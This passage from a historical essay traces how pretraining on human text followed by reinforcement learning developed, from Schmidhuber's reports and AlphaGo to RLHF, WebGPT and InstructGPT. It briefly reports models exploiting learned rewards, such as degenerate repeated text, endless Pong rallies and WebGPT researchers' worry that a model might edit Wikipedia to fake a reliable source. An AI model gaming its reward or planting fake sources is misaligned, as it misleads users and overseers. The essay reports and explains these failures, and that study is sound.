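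ONE's dreaming, described in the 2018 report, is a second real match. It resembles the stage in which DeepSeek trained R1 on a model's own correct solutions, and also STaR, a 2022 method that retrains a language model on its own successful reasoning. R1-Zero had no such stage, so the word "distilled" applies only to R1.

C has to learn from scratch how to query M through activations, whereas a language model takes questions in the same language it has learned to predict. Its pretraining data also contains countless examples of people working through problems in writing. Broad human text therefore supplies a large part of what C was supposed to find by trial and error, yet Schmidhuber's reports hardly mention text except as a way to summarise videos. The difference in the form of reasoning, at least, may be narrowing. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms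 AI Safety Experts* (2026), described a technique called "recurrent depth" that lets OpenAI's Astra model work outside the usual sequential thinking. Such reasoning would resemble C's wordless exchanges with M more than o1's written reasoning did.

The order of stages is also less clear than the later claims suggest. If the 2015 procedure starts at step 1, C first learns alongside an untrained M, and M improves only by training on the experience C has gathered. Prediction training comes entirely first only in cases like the toy-box robot. Schmidhuber has a better claim to the general principle, because the 2018 report describes 1991 experiments in which unsupervised pretraining made later tasks easier to learn. The blogger akmaier, in *Five Months in Munich*, accepts that the "P" in ChatGPT, which stands for "pretrained", traces back to that work, though the essay's full title adds "Without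 Erasing the Decades That Made It Scale".

Schmidhuber was right that reward could teach many skills in succession, but he wrongly expected trial and error to remain slow and confined to small networks, with most of the learning coming from gradient-based imitation. Policy gradients, which he listed among the options, worked directly on very large networks once these had been trained on enough text. His reward is whatever the environment provides, although in 2018 he let a criterion set by the user determine when a task counts as solved, which is close to a checkable reward. He offered no date or probability. By 2015 he had worked on predictors and controllers for 25 years, which gave him a stake of a kind, but only in the general approach. He deserves substantial credit for the idea that reward can teach a network to reason with what it has learned from prediction, but little for foreseeing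 the particular method that worked.

### Language models as a starting point for RL

By 2019, networks pretrained on large amounts of text, such as Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2, had improved results on many language tasks. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*, Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019) asked how such networks could help RL. Like LeCun that year, they objected that RL needs far more practice than people do, and added that it often fails on tasks only slightly different from those it trained on. People have written down much of the knowledge that lets them learn faster.

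Luketina and colleagues suggested that self-supervised training on generic language data "might similarly help to initialize RL agents", which means that reinforcement learning would start from weights already set by prediction. In a video game with a locked door, for example, an agent that starts with random weights has to find the key by chance, carry it to the door and collect a reward before it can learn that the two go together. A model trained on a wide range of text already gives a high probability to "opening doors" after "a key is used for". Luketina and colleagues also imagined agents that learn to look up information they need for a task, as the agents of 2026 routinely do.

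Very little existing work had gone that far. In their survey, Luketina and colleagues found that most researchers used artificial language, built from templates such as "what colour is the object in the room", and that attempts with real text mostly relied on small collections. Text that helped an agent usually came from a task-specific source, such as a game manual. They separated tasks that require language, such as following instructions, from those where language only makes learning easier. They recommended pretrained language models mainly as a source of world knowledge for agents that move through games and rooms.

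The survey passes the first two tests more clearly than either of Schmidhuber's reports. It proposes pretraining on general human text, followed by RL, and at least one passage puts both in the same network. It also discusses where rewards could come from, including a learned module that judges whether an agent has carried out a written instruction. But it does not suggest that RL would make the language model itself better at reasoning. It treats language as a way to help an agent play a game, so it gave readers no reason to expect a model that writes thousands of words of reasoning to answer an exam question. It is also cautious, saying that the time was right for the research without forecasting how well it would turn out.

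### Parascandolo's seminar at MIT

The abstract of a seminar on 15 March 2021 outlines the missing idea. The speaker, Giambattista Parascandolo, was finishing a doctorate at ETH Zürich and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences announced the talk as "Taking artificial neural networks beyond the training distribution", meaning beyond the kinds of examples a network has trained on. Most of the talk covered finished work on how networks could recombine what they know, find stable patterns, learn abstract models and plan far ahead. The abstract also lists three topics for future research, including "neural open-ended reasoning" and "sample efficiency using language as a substrate for reasoning in RL".

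A substrate is the medium in which something takes place, so the second phrase describes an agent that reasons in language while learning from reward. That is closer to o1 than Schmidhuber's exchanges of activations or the survey's use of text as a store of facts. The phrase came before the best-known experiments in which language models wrote out intermediate steps, the "scratchpads" of late 2021. MIT's notice gives the date of the event and the wording, so neither depends on anyone's memory.

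The abstract is only a few words long and can be read in two ways. On the more natural reading, reasoning in language would improve an RL agent's "sample efficiency", meaning that it would learn any task from fewer attempts. On the other, RL would improve the reasoning, which is mainly what happens with o1. The abstract does not mention GPT, pretraining, scale or a source of reward, so it could also describe a plan to teach a small agent to get through a maze by reasoning in words.

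Parascandolo's own account fills several of these gaps. He says the talk was the last stage of an interview for a professorship, in a process that began in 2020, and that his research plan proposed using GPT for reasoning. If the slides posted with his account include that proposal, the talk passes two more tests, because GPT is pretrained on broad text and any RL would have come afterwards. A copy archived in 2021 would show whether the proposal was in the slides then, since they could have been revised later. Even if it was, proposing to use GPT for reasoning is not the same as proposing to train it at scale by reward.

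In the same account, written after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, Parascandolo says that a large part of the hiring committee called the plan nonsense. This detail would do the most to make the proposal look foresighted, but it has the weakest evidence in the story. It is one candidate's memory of other people's reactions, written down years later, after the idea had succeeded. Parascandolo also does not say whether the committee objected to language models, to reasoning in general or to the way the plan combined them.

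Parascandolo's direction was unusual but not unique. *On language modeling and future abstract reasoning research* discusses how language models might lead to abstract reasoning. This sketch was begun during a fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies worst-case outcomes of AI. It lists papers from autumn 2020 on RL and reasoning for language models, including one on training summarisers from human ratings. A committee of brain scientists may have been less familiar with this direction than people who followed language models closely.

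Parascandolo acted on the plan when he joined OpenAI's RL team in October 2021, and OpenAI later named him among 21 "foundational contributors" to the reasoning research behind o1. Joining the team is better evidence of commitment than a line in an abstract, but it doesn't show what chance of success he gave the plan in March 2021. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), dates the first results that gave him confidence in scaling up this kind of training to mid-2023, more than two years after the seminar.

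## Experiments in games and translation: imitation first, reinforcement learning second

Schmidhuber's reports contained no experiments, and Parascandolo's idea was one phrase in an abstract. Since the mid-2010s, engineers in narrower fields had been training networks to copy people and then improving the same networks with reward.

### AlphaGo

DeepMind first trained its Go program to imitate human players. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a network to predict the human move in 28.4 million positions from games between strong players on an online server. On positions it had not seen, the network chose the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier network.

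They then copied its weights into a second network, which played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The only reward was the result, $z = +1$ for a win and $-1$ for a loss. After each game, the weights $\rho$ changed according to

$$\Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}\, z,$$

where $p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the network gave to its move $a_t$ in position $s_t$. Every move in a won game became more likely and every move in a lost game less likely, including the bad moves of winners and the good moves of losers. Over enough games these errors average out.

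Imitation training took three weeks on 50 graphics chips. Reinforcement learning took one day on the same number of chips, long enough for 1.28 million games. The network it produced won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network, a gap of about one amateur rank. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, while choosing moves without looking ahead. An earlier imitation network had won 11% of its games against Pachi, though it was also less accurate at imitation.

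In real matches, AlphaGo used a search program to look ahead at promising moves. The search worked better with suggestions from the imitation network than from the stronger RL network. Silver and colleagues supposed this was because people consider a variety of good moves, whereas RL concentrates on the single best one. Researchers still argue about a similar narrowing in language models.

AlphaGo still used the RL network indirectly. DeepMind had it play 30 million games against itself and used those games to train a value network, which predicted the winner from a position. The full program won at least 95% of its games against versions without the value network. That figure is an upper limit on RL's contribution, because a value network trained on games played by the imitation network would also have helped somewhat.

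### Rewarding translations and summaries

At about the same time, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) applied the same order of training to text in the laboratory that LeCun ran at Facebook. Their paper, *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, describes two faults in training by next-word prediction. First, the model always continues correct text during training but continues its own text in use, so its mistakes accumulate. Second, prediction does not train the model for the scores developers use to judge finished sentences, such as BLEU for translations and ROUGE for summaries, which count the words and phrases shared with a human version. RL addresses both faults because the model writes a whole sentence and receives its score as the reward.

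After ordinary prediction training, the researchers used reward for only the last two or three words of each sentence and kept prediction for the rest. They then gradually extended the rewarded part backwards until it covered the whole sentence. RL from random weights never worked in any reasonable time. Their explanation is a small example of the sparse-reward problem. At each word, an untrained model chooses among about 10,000 options and a trained one among about 50.

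Google tried the method on a much larger scale. The engineers behind *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) trained a network on 36 million pairs of English and French sentences for six days, then refined it with RL for three. For each sentence they sampled 15 translations and compared rewards with the average, much as DeepSeek later did with 16 answers. Their reward, GLEU, counts every run of one to four words that the output shares with a human translation:

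$$\text{GLEU} = \min\left(\frac{\text{shared runs}}{\text{runs in the output}},\ \frac{\text{shared runs}}{\text{runs in the human version}}\right).$$

Suppose the human version is "the shop opens at nine tomorrow", which contains 18 such runs. The fragment "the shop opens" contains 6 runs, all shared with the human version, so it scores 6/18, or 0.33. The correct paraphrase "tomorrow the store opens at nine" shares 8 of its 18 runs and scores 0.44, so its reward is only slightly higher than the fragment's.

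| Task | Measure | After prediction | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranzato and colleagues: headlines for news stories | ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 16.22 |
| Ranzato and colleagues: German to English | BLEU | 17.74 | 20.73 |
| Ranzato and colleagues: image captions | BLEU | 27.8 | 29.16 |
| Google: English to French | BLEU | 38.95 | 39.92 |
| Google: English to German | BLEU | 24.67 | 24.60 |
| Google: English to French, eight models combined | BLEU | 40.35 | 41.16 |
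| Google: the same combined models | human rating, 0 to 6 | 4.46 | 4.44 |

RL raised the BLEU score but not the ratings people gave. Google asked people fluent in both languages to rate translations of 500 sentences, and the average rating was 4.46 without RL and 4.44 with it. Human translations scored 4.82, so there was still room to improve. Google's engineers suggested that the sample was too small, that the BLEU gain was too slight for people to notice, or that BLEU was a poor measure of quality. They then left RL out of their experiments on Google's own, much larger translation datasets.

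Other results support the third explanation. In Facebook's summarisation experiment, training on ROUGE raised the ROUGE score but cut BLEU, a closely related measure, from 8.16 to 5.80. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) compared several versions of a summariser. The version trained purely on reward in its second stage scored highest on two ROUGE measures, but human raters found its summaries the least readable. The most readable summaries came from the version trained on both reward and prediction in that stage.

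A better reward could help. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) also rewarded summaries for including the article's important points and following logically from it. Raters preferred these summaries to an earlier system's for both relevance and readability. The earlier system came from another group, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of RL.

By the end of the decade, training by imitation and then by RL was routine, but its reputation was mixed. Wu, Tian and colleagues used it in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2018) to reach the best published result on a Chinese–English test, but warned that RL was unstable with deep models and large datasets. A survey, *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), reports that RL was usually used to refine a model already trained by prediction, and that it seldom improved the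 strongest systems. Translation specialists thus had good reason to doubt that more RL would improve language models much. The obvious remedy was a reward closer to what people wanted, which OpenAI pursued with RLHF on GPT-2.

### AlphaGo Zero drops the human games

In October 2017 DeepMind published a result that made the first stage look unnecessary. AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and learned without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained it by repeating three steps:

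1. Before each move, the program searches through 1,600 simulated continuations, guided by the network's estimates of which moves are good and who is winning.
2. It plays a move that the search favours, usually a better one than the network would have chosen alone.
3. Training then shifts the network's move estimates towards the search's choices and its forecast of the winner towards the actual result, so the next search starts from better estimates.

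After three days and 4.9 million games, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm but had started from human games. DeepMind (2017) said the new program was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The computer scientist Satinder Singh, quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), concluded more generally that systems based on RL "can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise".

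The experiments showed that Go programs can do without human games, but they did not establish whether starting from human games does any harm. Much of the 100–0 margin came from a better network design. In a separate test, two changes to the design each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The match against Master is a fairer comparison, but Master also kept some hand-designed inputs and an older method of evaluating positions. Silver and colleagues trained a network of the new design on human games, and AlphaGo Zero overtook it within a day, but that network received no RL after imitation.

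Go also suits learning from scratch unusually well. The program has the exact rules, so it can simulate any continuation with little computation. Every game ends, and a few lines of code determine the winner. The program plays against itself, so its opponent is never too strong to beat. Silver and colleagues acknowledged that their method was "most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information", meaning games where one player's gain is the other's loss and both see the whole board.

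Open-ended writing has none of these advantages. No program can simulate a reader's response to a letter of condolence or compute whether the letter succeeded. Mathematics is an intermediate case because code can often check answers, but an untrained network almost never finds correct ones.

Language also differs from Go in that words work only because other people use them the same way. AlphaGo Zero came to prefer corner sequences that no human had played, and this was an achievement because a Go move only has to help win the game. A machine that invented an efficient private language would have failed at its task. DeepSeek's R1-Zero had a mild form of this problem when it mixed English and Chinese. Although its name recalls AlphaGo Zero, R1-Zero still started from a pretrained model.

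### StarCraft and the return of human data

Two years after AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind returned to learning from human games for StarCraft II, a video game in which players build an economy and an army on a map they can only partly see. A player has about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step and takes thousands in a game. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* why trial and error gets stuck. To switch to aircraft, a program that fights well with ground units must carry out a long, exact series of steps and then learn to fly the aircraft well. Clumsy attempts along the way lose games, so the program learns to keep using ground units.

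Their program, AlphaStar, first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. At that point it ranked above 84% of human players. It then trained with RL for 44 days in a league of twelve agents, some of which were trained to find weaknesses in the others. Each agent ran on 32 of Google's AI chips. The final version ranked above 99.8% of players.

DeepMind also measured what the human data contributed, in smaller experiments on one map:

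| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None, RL from scratch | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then RL | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting away from the imitation agent | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following strategies from human games | 1,540 |

The agent trained from scratch was worse than the game's weakest built-in opponent, "very easy", which was rated 418. In the middle rows, adding RL after imitation gained only 84 points, and adding the penalty that kept the agent close to human play throughout RL gained another 380. Imitation followed by RL was not enough by itself, because an agent could lose what it had learned from people before it learned anything better from reward. DeepSeek later used a related penalty.

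These trials were short, so RL from scratch might have done better with far more computing power. OpenAI Five, a program for the team game Dota 2, had beaten professionals earlier in 2019 without learning from human games. Vinyals and colleagues point out that it played under simplified rules and learned from handcrafted rewards. Such rewards can come for progress during a game, which makes learning from scratch much easier than when the only reward is for winning.

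### What the researchers expected

The researchers acknowledged that others had used this order of stages before. Vinyals and colleagues wrote that imitation combined with RL "has been used several times in the past", and gave AlphaGo as an example. Ranzato and colleagues cited work on vision and speech recognition, some of it from 2014, that trained networks by prediction before applying RL. Anyone who proposed the same order for language models in 2020 was extending a known technique, and deserves credit mainly for expecting it to work on a general system.

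None of these papers predicted the later use of pretraining followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues came closest in 2016, when they expressed hope that "human-level performance can now be achieved in other seemingly intractable artificial intelligence domains". They based this hope on combining search with neural networks, and the word "domains" suggests they had in mind a series of separate programs. The AlphaStar paper mentions personal assistants, self-driving cars and robots, and concludes that general-purpose learning algorithms "may have a substantial effect on complex real-world problems". Google's translation paper does not include reinforcement learning among its four key findings. "Reward is enough", a later paper on general intelligence by Silver and others, gives the central role to reward.

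None of these systems was first trained on broad human text either. Google's paper calls its network "pre-trained", but that training used translations, and RL then refined the network on the same task, translation.

Some of the people involved did go on to work on general systems. Wojciech Zaremba, who co-wrote Facebook's paper, and Ilya Sutskever, who helped design and train AlphaGo's networks, were among the founders of OpenAI in December 2015. They therefore brought first-hand experience of two-stage training to the company years before it had a language model worth trying it on.

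## Experiments with human feedback on pretrained language models, 2017 to early 2022

Translation and summarisation researchers had found that RL could raise a score such as BLEU without improving the text. People can often recognise good work even when they can't write a formula for it. From 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind therefore tried to learn the reward from human judgements. They started with robots and video games, and OpenAI applied the method to language models in 2019.

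### Teaching a robot to do backflips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players without access to the true reward. The network that chose the actions started from random weights. A person watched pairs of clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and picked the better one in each pair. A reward model trained on these choices supplied the reward.

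With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari results, from 5,500 comparisons per game, were less consistent. The agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, but at the driving game Enduro it beat the same kind of agent trained on the real score. An untrained agent rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely scores, but the human judges also rewarded it for getting close.

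In the most striking result, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 human comparisons between pairs of clips, which took less than an hour to collect. A backflip would have been hard to specify in a reward function or to demonstrate with that body, but anyone could tell which of two clips looked more like one.

The experiments also showed how a learned reward can fail. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. The reward network had been trained only on clumsy early play, so its predictions were unreliable once the agent improved. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people needed to give feedback throughout training.

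They hoped to eventually make learning from human preferences as easy as learning from a programmed reward, so that powerful RL systems could serve complex human values. The experiments did not involve language or pretraining.

### Reward modelling as a route to capable agents

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind turned the technique into a research programme. They wanted machine learning to help with tasks from answering emails to software engineering and running a business. They thought RL was general enough for "essentially all economically valuable tasks that can be done on a computer", since an agent can use a mouse and keyboard. Such tasks have no built-in score, but a reward model could supply one.

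The programme assumes that a network can learn what a user wants accurately enough, and that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. For example, someone who can't write a program to plan delivery routes can still see whether the routes it plans are short. If judging is easier, an agent can become better at a task than the people who train it, which is difficult if it only copies them.

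Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling for tasks too complex for people to judge unaided. Agents trained on easier tasks would help people evaluate agents on harder ones. For example, an agent that finds bugs could help a person grade a stronger agent's code. They wanted a method that would keep working for agents with superhuman performance in many fields, but warned that success was not guaranteed and that their research direction was not a finished plan.

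The tasks they listed are close to those that companies gave AI agents in 2026, but their account of where the agents' skill would come from is further from what happened. Their basic setup has a user, a reward model and an agent that learns by acting in its environment, with no stage of pretraining on text. They claimed as one advantage that developers could plug in more capable RL agents as other researchers invented them.

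### How RLHF works on a language model

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied this setup to a pretrained network, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights. Their method, with small changes, became the standard form of RLHF.

The first step is to collect comparisons, in which a person picks the best of several responses the language model wrote to the same prompt. Ziegler and colleagues had tried asking for scores from 1 to 10, but two careful people would use the scale differently, and their scores drifted over time.

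The second step is to train the reward model. Engineers copy the language model and replace its last layer, which gives a probability for every token, with one that gives a single number, $r(x, y)$, for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The reward model therefore also benefits from pretraining, because it can already read. When the data are pairs, as in OpenAI's later studies, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{better}}) - r(x, y_{\text{worse}})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

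The function $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the reward model scores one summary at 1.5 and another at 0.5, it predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer the first. If the person prefers the first, the loss is 0.31. If the person prefers the second, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the scores closer together.

In the third step, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an RL algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Ziegler and colleagues collected up to 60,000 human choices per task, but the model wrote two million responses in each RL run, more than people could have judged.

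Left alone, this step ruins the model, because it soon finds strange text that the reward model happens to score highly. When Ziegler and colleagues asked for cheerful stories with no further constraint, they got strings such as "easily easily easily!" They therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the pretrained model:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

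Here $\rho$ is the probability that the original model gives the response, $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model writes a summary once in 1,000 tries and the model in training writes it once in 10. The ratio is 100, and its natural logarithm is about 4.6. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, the penalty is about 0.46. If the reward model gives the summary a score of 2, the model in training receives a reward of about 1.54.

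The penalty keeps the text fluent and varied. It also keeps the responses similar to those the reward model learned from, where its scores are most reliable. If training could run until nothing improved, the result would be

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}.$$

In other words, RL multiplies each of the original model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward. Suppose the original model gives a dull sentence with a reward of 0 a probability of 90%, and a vivid sentence with a reward of 1 a probability of 10%. With $\beta = 1$, the vivid sentence's probability rises to 23%. With $\beta = 0.5$ it rises to 45%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ to more than 99.9%. A sentence that the original model could never write would still have a probability of zero, whatever its reward.

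### Results with GPT-2

The method needed little data to change a model's writing style. After a model was trained on 5,000 human comparisons, people preferred its story continuations to the original model's 88% of the time when the goal was a positive mood, and 86% of the time when the goal was vivid description.

Summarization went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the model had mostly learned to copy. It copied 71% of the sentences in its summaries of Reddit posts and 98% in its summaries of news articles. Paid raters preferred its Reddit summaries to those written by people 96% of the time, but they slightly preferred summaries made by copying the first three sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters were looking for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy, instead of judging the summaries as the researchers wanted.

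An overnight accident showed that pretraining had made the model fluent and that the reward determined what it wrote. A programming error reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty. The penalty still kept the text natural, but training now favored text that people would rate lowest. The researchers had told raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent.

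In the paper's conclusion, Ziegler and colleagues call human reward learning for language important "both from a capability and safety perspective". On capability, they cite the faults in prediction training and automatic scores that translation and summarisation researchers had already encountered. They give dialogue as an example of a task whose goal is hard to define without a human participant. They therefore wanted better performance from RL as well as better behaviour, but did not say how much better.

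### The limits of prediction, according to the GPT-3 paper

In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights that was at the time the most impressive demonstration of what prediction alone could do. Yet *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it, argues in its limitations section that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits".

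The paper gives three reasons. Prediction treats every token as equally important, although some matter much more than others. It also requires every task to be framed as text to continue, whereas a useful assistant "might be better thought of as taking goal-directed actions". Finally, a model trained only on text has not learned from video or the physical world. The paper lists several promising additions, including learning the objective from humans (for which it cites the GPT-2 experiments), fine-tuning with RL, and adding other kinds of data such as images.

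The passage places RL after broad pretraining, in a paper that Dario Amodei, Ilya Sutskever and Daniel Ziegler co-wrote. They had less reason than most to play down prediction, since they had just taken it further than anyone else.

However, the passage is a weak forecast. It says only that promising directions "might include" RL, and it gives images equal weight. "Likely to hit limits" has no date or measure, so it is hard to see what would have proved it wrong. The passage also does not mention reasoning at length or predict how large the RL stage would become. It shows that leading researchers considered combining pretraining with RL in 2020, but not that they expected the combination to dominate.

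### Better summaries from better judgements

OpenAI returned to summaries later that year with larger models and closer supervision of its raters. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used GPT-3-style models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion weights. They first trained these to imitate Reddit users' summaries of their own posts, then applied RLHF with 64,832 comparisons. They gave raters detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. As a result, raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

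People preferred the smaller RLHF model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate, the figure was 43%. Part of the difference was due to length, because RLHF taught the models to write longer summaries. For the 6.7-billion-weight models, length explained about a third of the gap between RLHF and imitation. The comparison also favours RLHF because collecting the judgements took thousands of hours of paid work, and the researchers couldn't afford to pay for as much work on new, high-quality summaries for a model to imitate. The experiment therefore does not separate the benefit of RL from the benefit of careful human work.

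The RLHF models also transferred well to news articles. Without any training on news summaries, the larger one summarised articles almost as well as a model of the same size that had been trained on such summaries.

A further experiment showed why the second stage remained small. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models with progressively weaker penalties for moving away from the starting model, so that each moved further from it as it was optimized for reward. Human ratings improved at first, then fell while the reward model's scores kept rising. Eventually, people tended to dislike the summaries that the reward model scored highest. With a learned reward, more RL stopped helping fairly soon. Running it for longer required a better reward model, which required more human judgements.

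The researchers expected the method to spread to any task where people can compare results, including dialogue, question answering and music. They also believed the method was more likely than imitation to scale to tasks where good demonstrations take great skill or time. They were particularly interested in tasks that people can't easily judge, and suggested training AI systems to help people judge them, much as Leike and colleagues had.

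### WebGPT, an agent that did better without RL

In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues came closer to the agents of 2026 by training GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-only web browser. At each step, the model read a description of the page and gave a command, such as searching, following a link, scrolling or saving a quotation. After at most 100 steps, it wrote an answer with references.

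GPT-3 could already interpret text and combine information into an answer, and Nakano and colleagues called the use of pretrained models "crucial". But it hadn't been trained on the browser's commands, so the researchers first trained it to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations. They did not expect imitation to take it far beyond human performance, so they also collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers and used them to train a reward model. They used the reward model for RL and for best-of-64, which kept the highest-scoring of 64 answers written by the imitation model.

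People preferred the RL model's answers to the imitation model's 58% of the time, and preferred best-of-64 answers to the imitation model's 68% of the time. Adding RL to best-of-64 made little difference, so the researchers left RL out of their main system. People preferred that system's answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time.

Nakano and colleagues offered several explanations. With 64 attempts, the system could visit many more websites and choose between them afterwards. RL was also more likely to exploit errors in the reward model, and it made the answers less varied. RL's early advantage came partly from being compared with a poorly tuned imitation model, and careful tuning of that model closed much of the gap. RL had the practical benefit of using its extra compute during training, whereas best-of-64 needed 64 attempts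 for every question.

At the end of 2021, OpenAI had a pretrained model that took dozens of actions toward a goal, but the company's results gave little reason to put more computing power into RL. Its researchers still took seriously what RL might teach a more capable system. They wrote that a model that could fill in web forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source, and that RL would probably reinforce this even though no human had demonstrated it.

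### InstructGPT and the size of the second stage

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to ordinary requests from OpenAI's customers. The paper appeared in March 2022, just after the cut-off for early foresight, but it gives the clearest measurements of what OpenAI had built by then.

About 40 contractors supplied the human data. GPT-3 first learned to imitate good responses to some 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, which gave up to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. During RL, the model generated about 256,000 responses to 31,000 prompts, with a penalty of $\beta = 0.02$ for drifting from the version trained by imitation.

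People preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 85% of the time. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. They preferred InstructGPT to the model trained only by imitation about 73% of the time, which is the most relevant comparison for RL.

The RL that achieved this was tiny next to pretraining. The unit in this table is the petaflop/s-day, which means $10^{15}$ calculations a second for a day:

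| Stage | Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Imitation | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| RL, mixed with further prediction | 60 | 1.6% |

Even the 1.6% overstates RL's share, because for every response the model wrote during RL, the engineers also trained it to predict eight passages from GPT-3's original data. They did this because RL alone made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax". The extra prediction removed most of that loss. DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote about 20 times as many answers during RL as InstructGPT, and many of them ran to thousands of tokens, whereas InstructGPT's could not exceed about 1,000.

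Ouyang and colleagues concluded from these figures that, for their customers' requests, spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective at the time than training larger ones. This was an argument for moving resources from the first stage of training to the second, and their laboratory was able to act on it. But the argument was about how helpful people found the responses, not whether RL could teach a model to solve harder problems.

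### Steering an existing ability or creating a new one

A sceptic can object that these researchers wanted RL to steer abilities that a model already had, which is very different from foreseeing o1. The InstructGPT paper contains plenty of evidence for this objection. It described the problem as a mismatch between predicting web pages and following instructions. It reported that InstructGPT could answer questions about code, but noted that GPT-3 could too if prompted more carefully. Raters preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but this fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few good examples. The paper also counted it as a success that RLHF left most test scores roughly unchanged.

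RL with a penalty only reweights what the original model could already write, which also seems to support the sceptic, but the reweighting can be enormous. With $\beta = 0.02$, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's relative probability by $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. In practice, RL can reinforce only what the model actually writes, and 256,000 attempts will almost certainly miss a response with a one-in-a-billion chance. A longer run might reach that response by reinforcing easier successes first, but only if the reward stays reliable as the model changes. Whether RL steers a model or creates something new therefore depends partly on how much RL a developer can usefully do, which in 2021 was not much with a learned reward.

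The researchers' longer-term plans provide a better reply to the objection, because they show that these researchers did not think of RLHF only as a way to make chatbots polite. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train behaviour that people could recognise but not demonstrate, and since their robot started from random weights, its backflip was a new ability by any definition. Leike and colleagues aimed for superhuman agents that could do most valuable work on a computer. Ouyang and colleagues described RLHF as "an important building block in several proposals to align superhuman systems". Some of the same people worked on several of these papers. Paul Christiano helped write the studies of 2017, 2019 and 2020, and he and Jan Leike both helped write the InstructGPT paper.

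This reply is only partly right. Most of these plans were about controlling very capable systems and did not specify how developers would build them. In the 2018 programme, RL was expected to produce the capability, but training did not start from a model of human text. The experiments from 2019 onwards started from such a model but used little RL. None of these papers forecast that large-scale RL would turn a language model into a superhuman agent.

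It is also unclear whether a bolder attempt would have worked. Lambert cites several sources as saying that RL for reasoning became workable only with the leading models of about 2024, because earlier models were not capable enough. The small second stage of 2022 may have been a sensible response to the models and rewards of the time, so it is poor evidence of what the researchers expected to come later.

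### The six tests

From 2019 these projects had the right order of stages and the right kind of data, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned from broad human text before OpenAI trained the same networks further with RL. OpenAI had therefore built a small version of the two-stage path years before o1, which is stronger evidence that the combination was possible than a proposal would be. The work of 2017 and 2018 had neither the right order of stages nor the right kind of data.

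The experiments fall well short of large-scale RL. RL used little computing power and was not needed in WebGPT. The best evidence of larger ambitions is the 2018 programme, with its software engineers and business managers. The next best is Stiennon and colleagues' view that RLHF would scale to tasks too hard for people to demonstrate.

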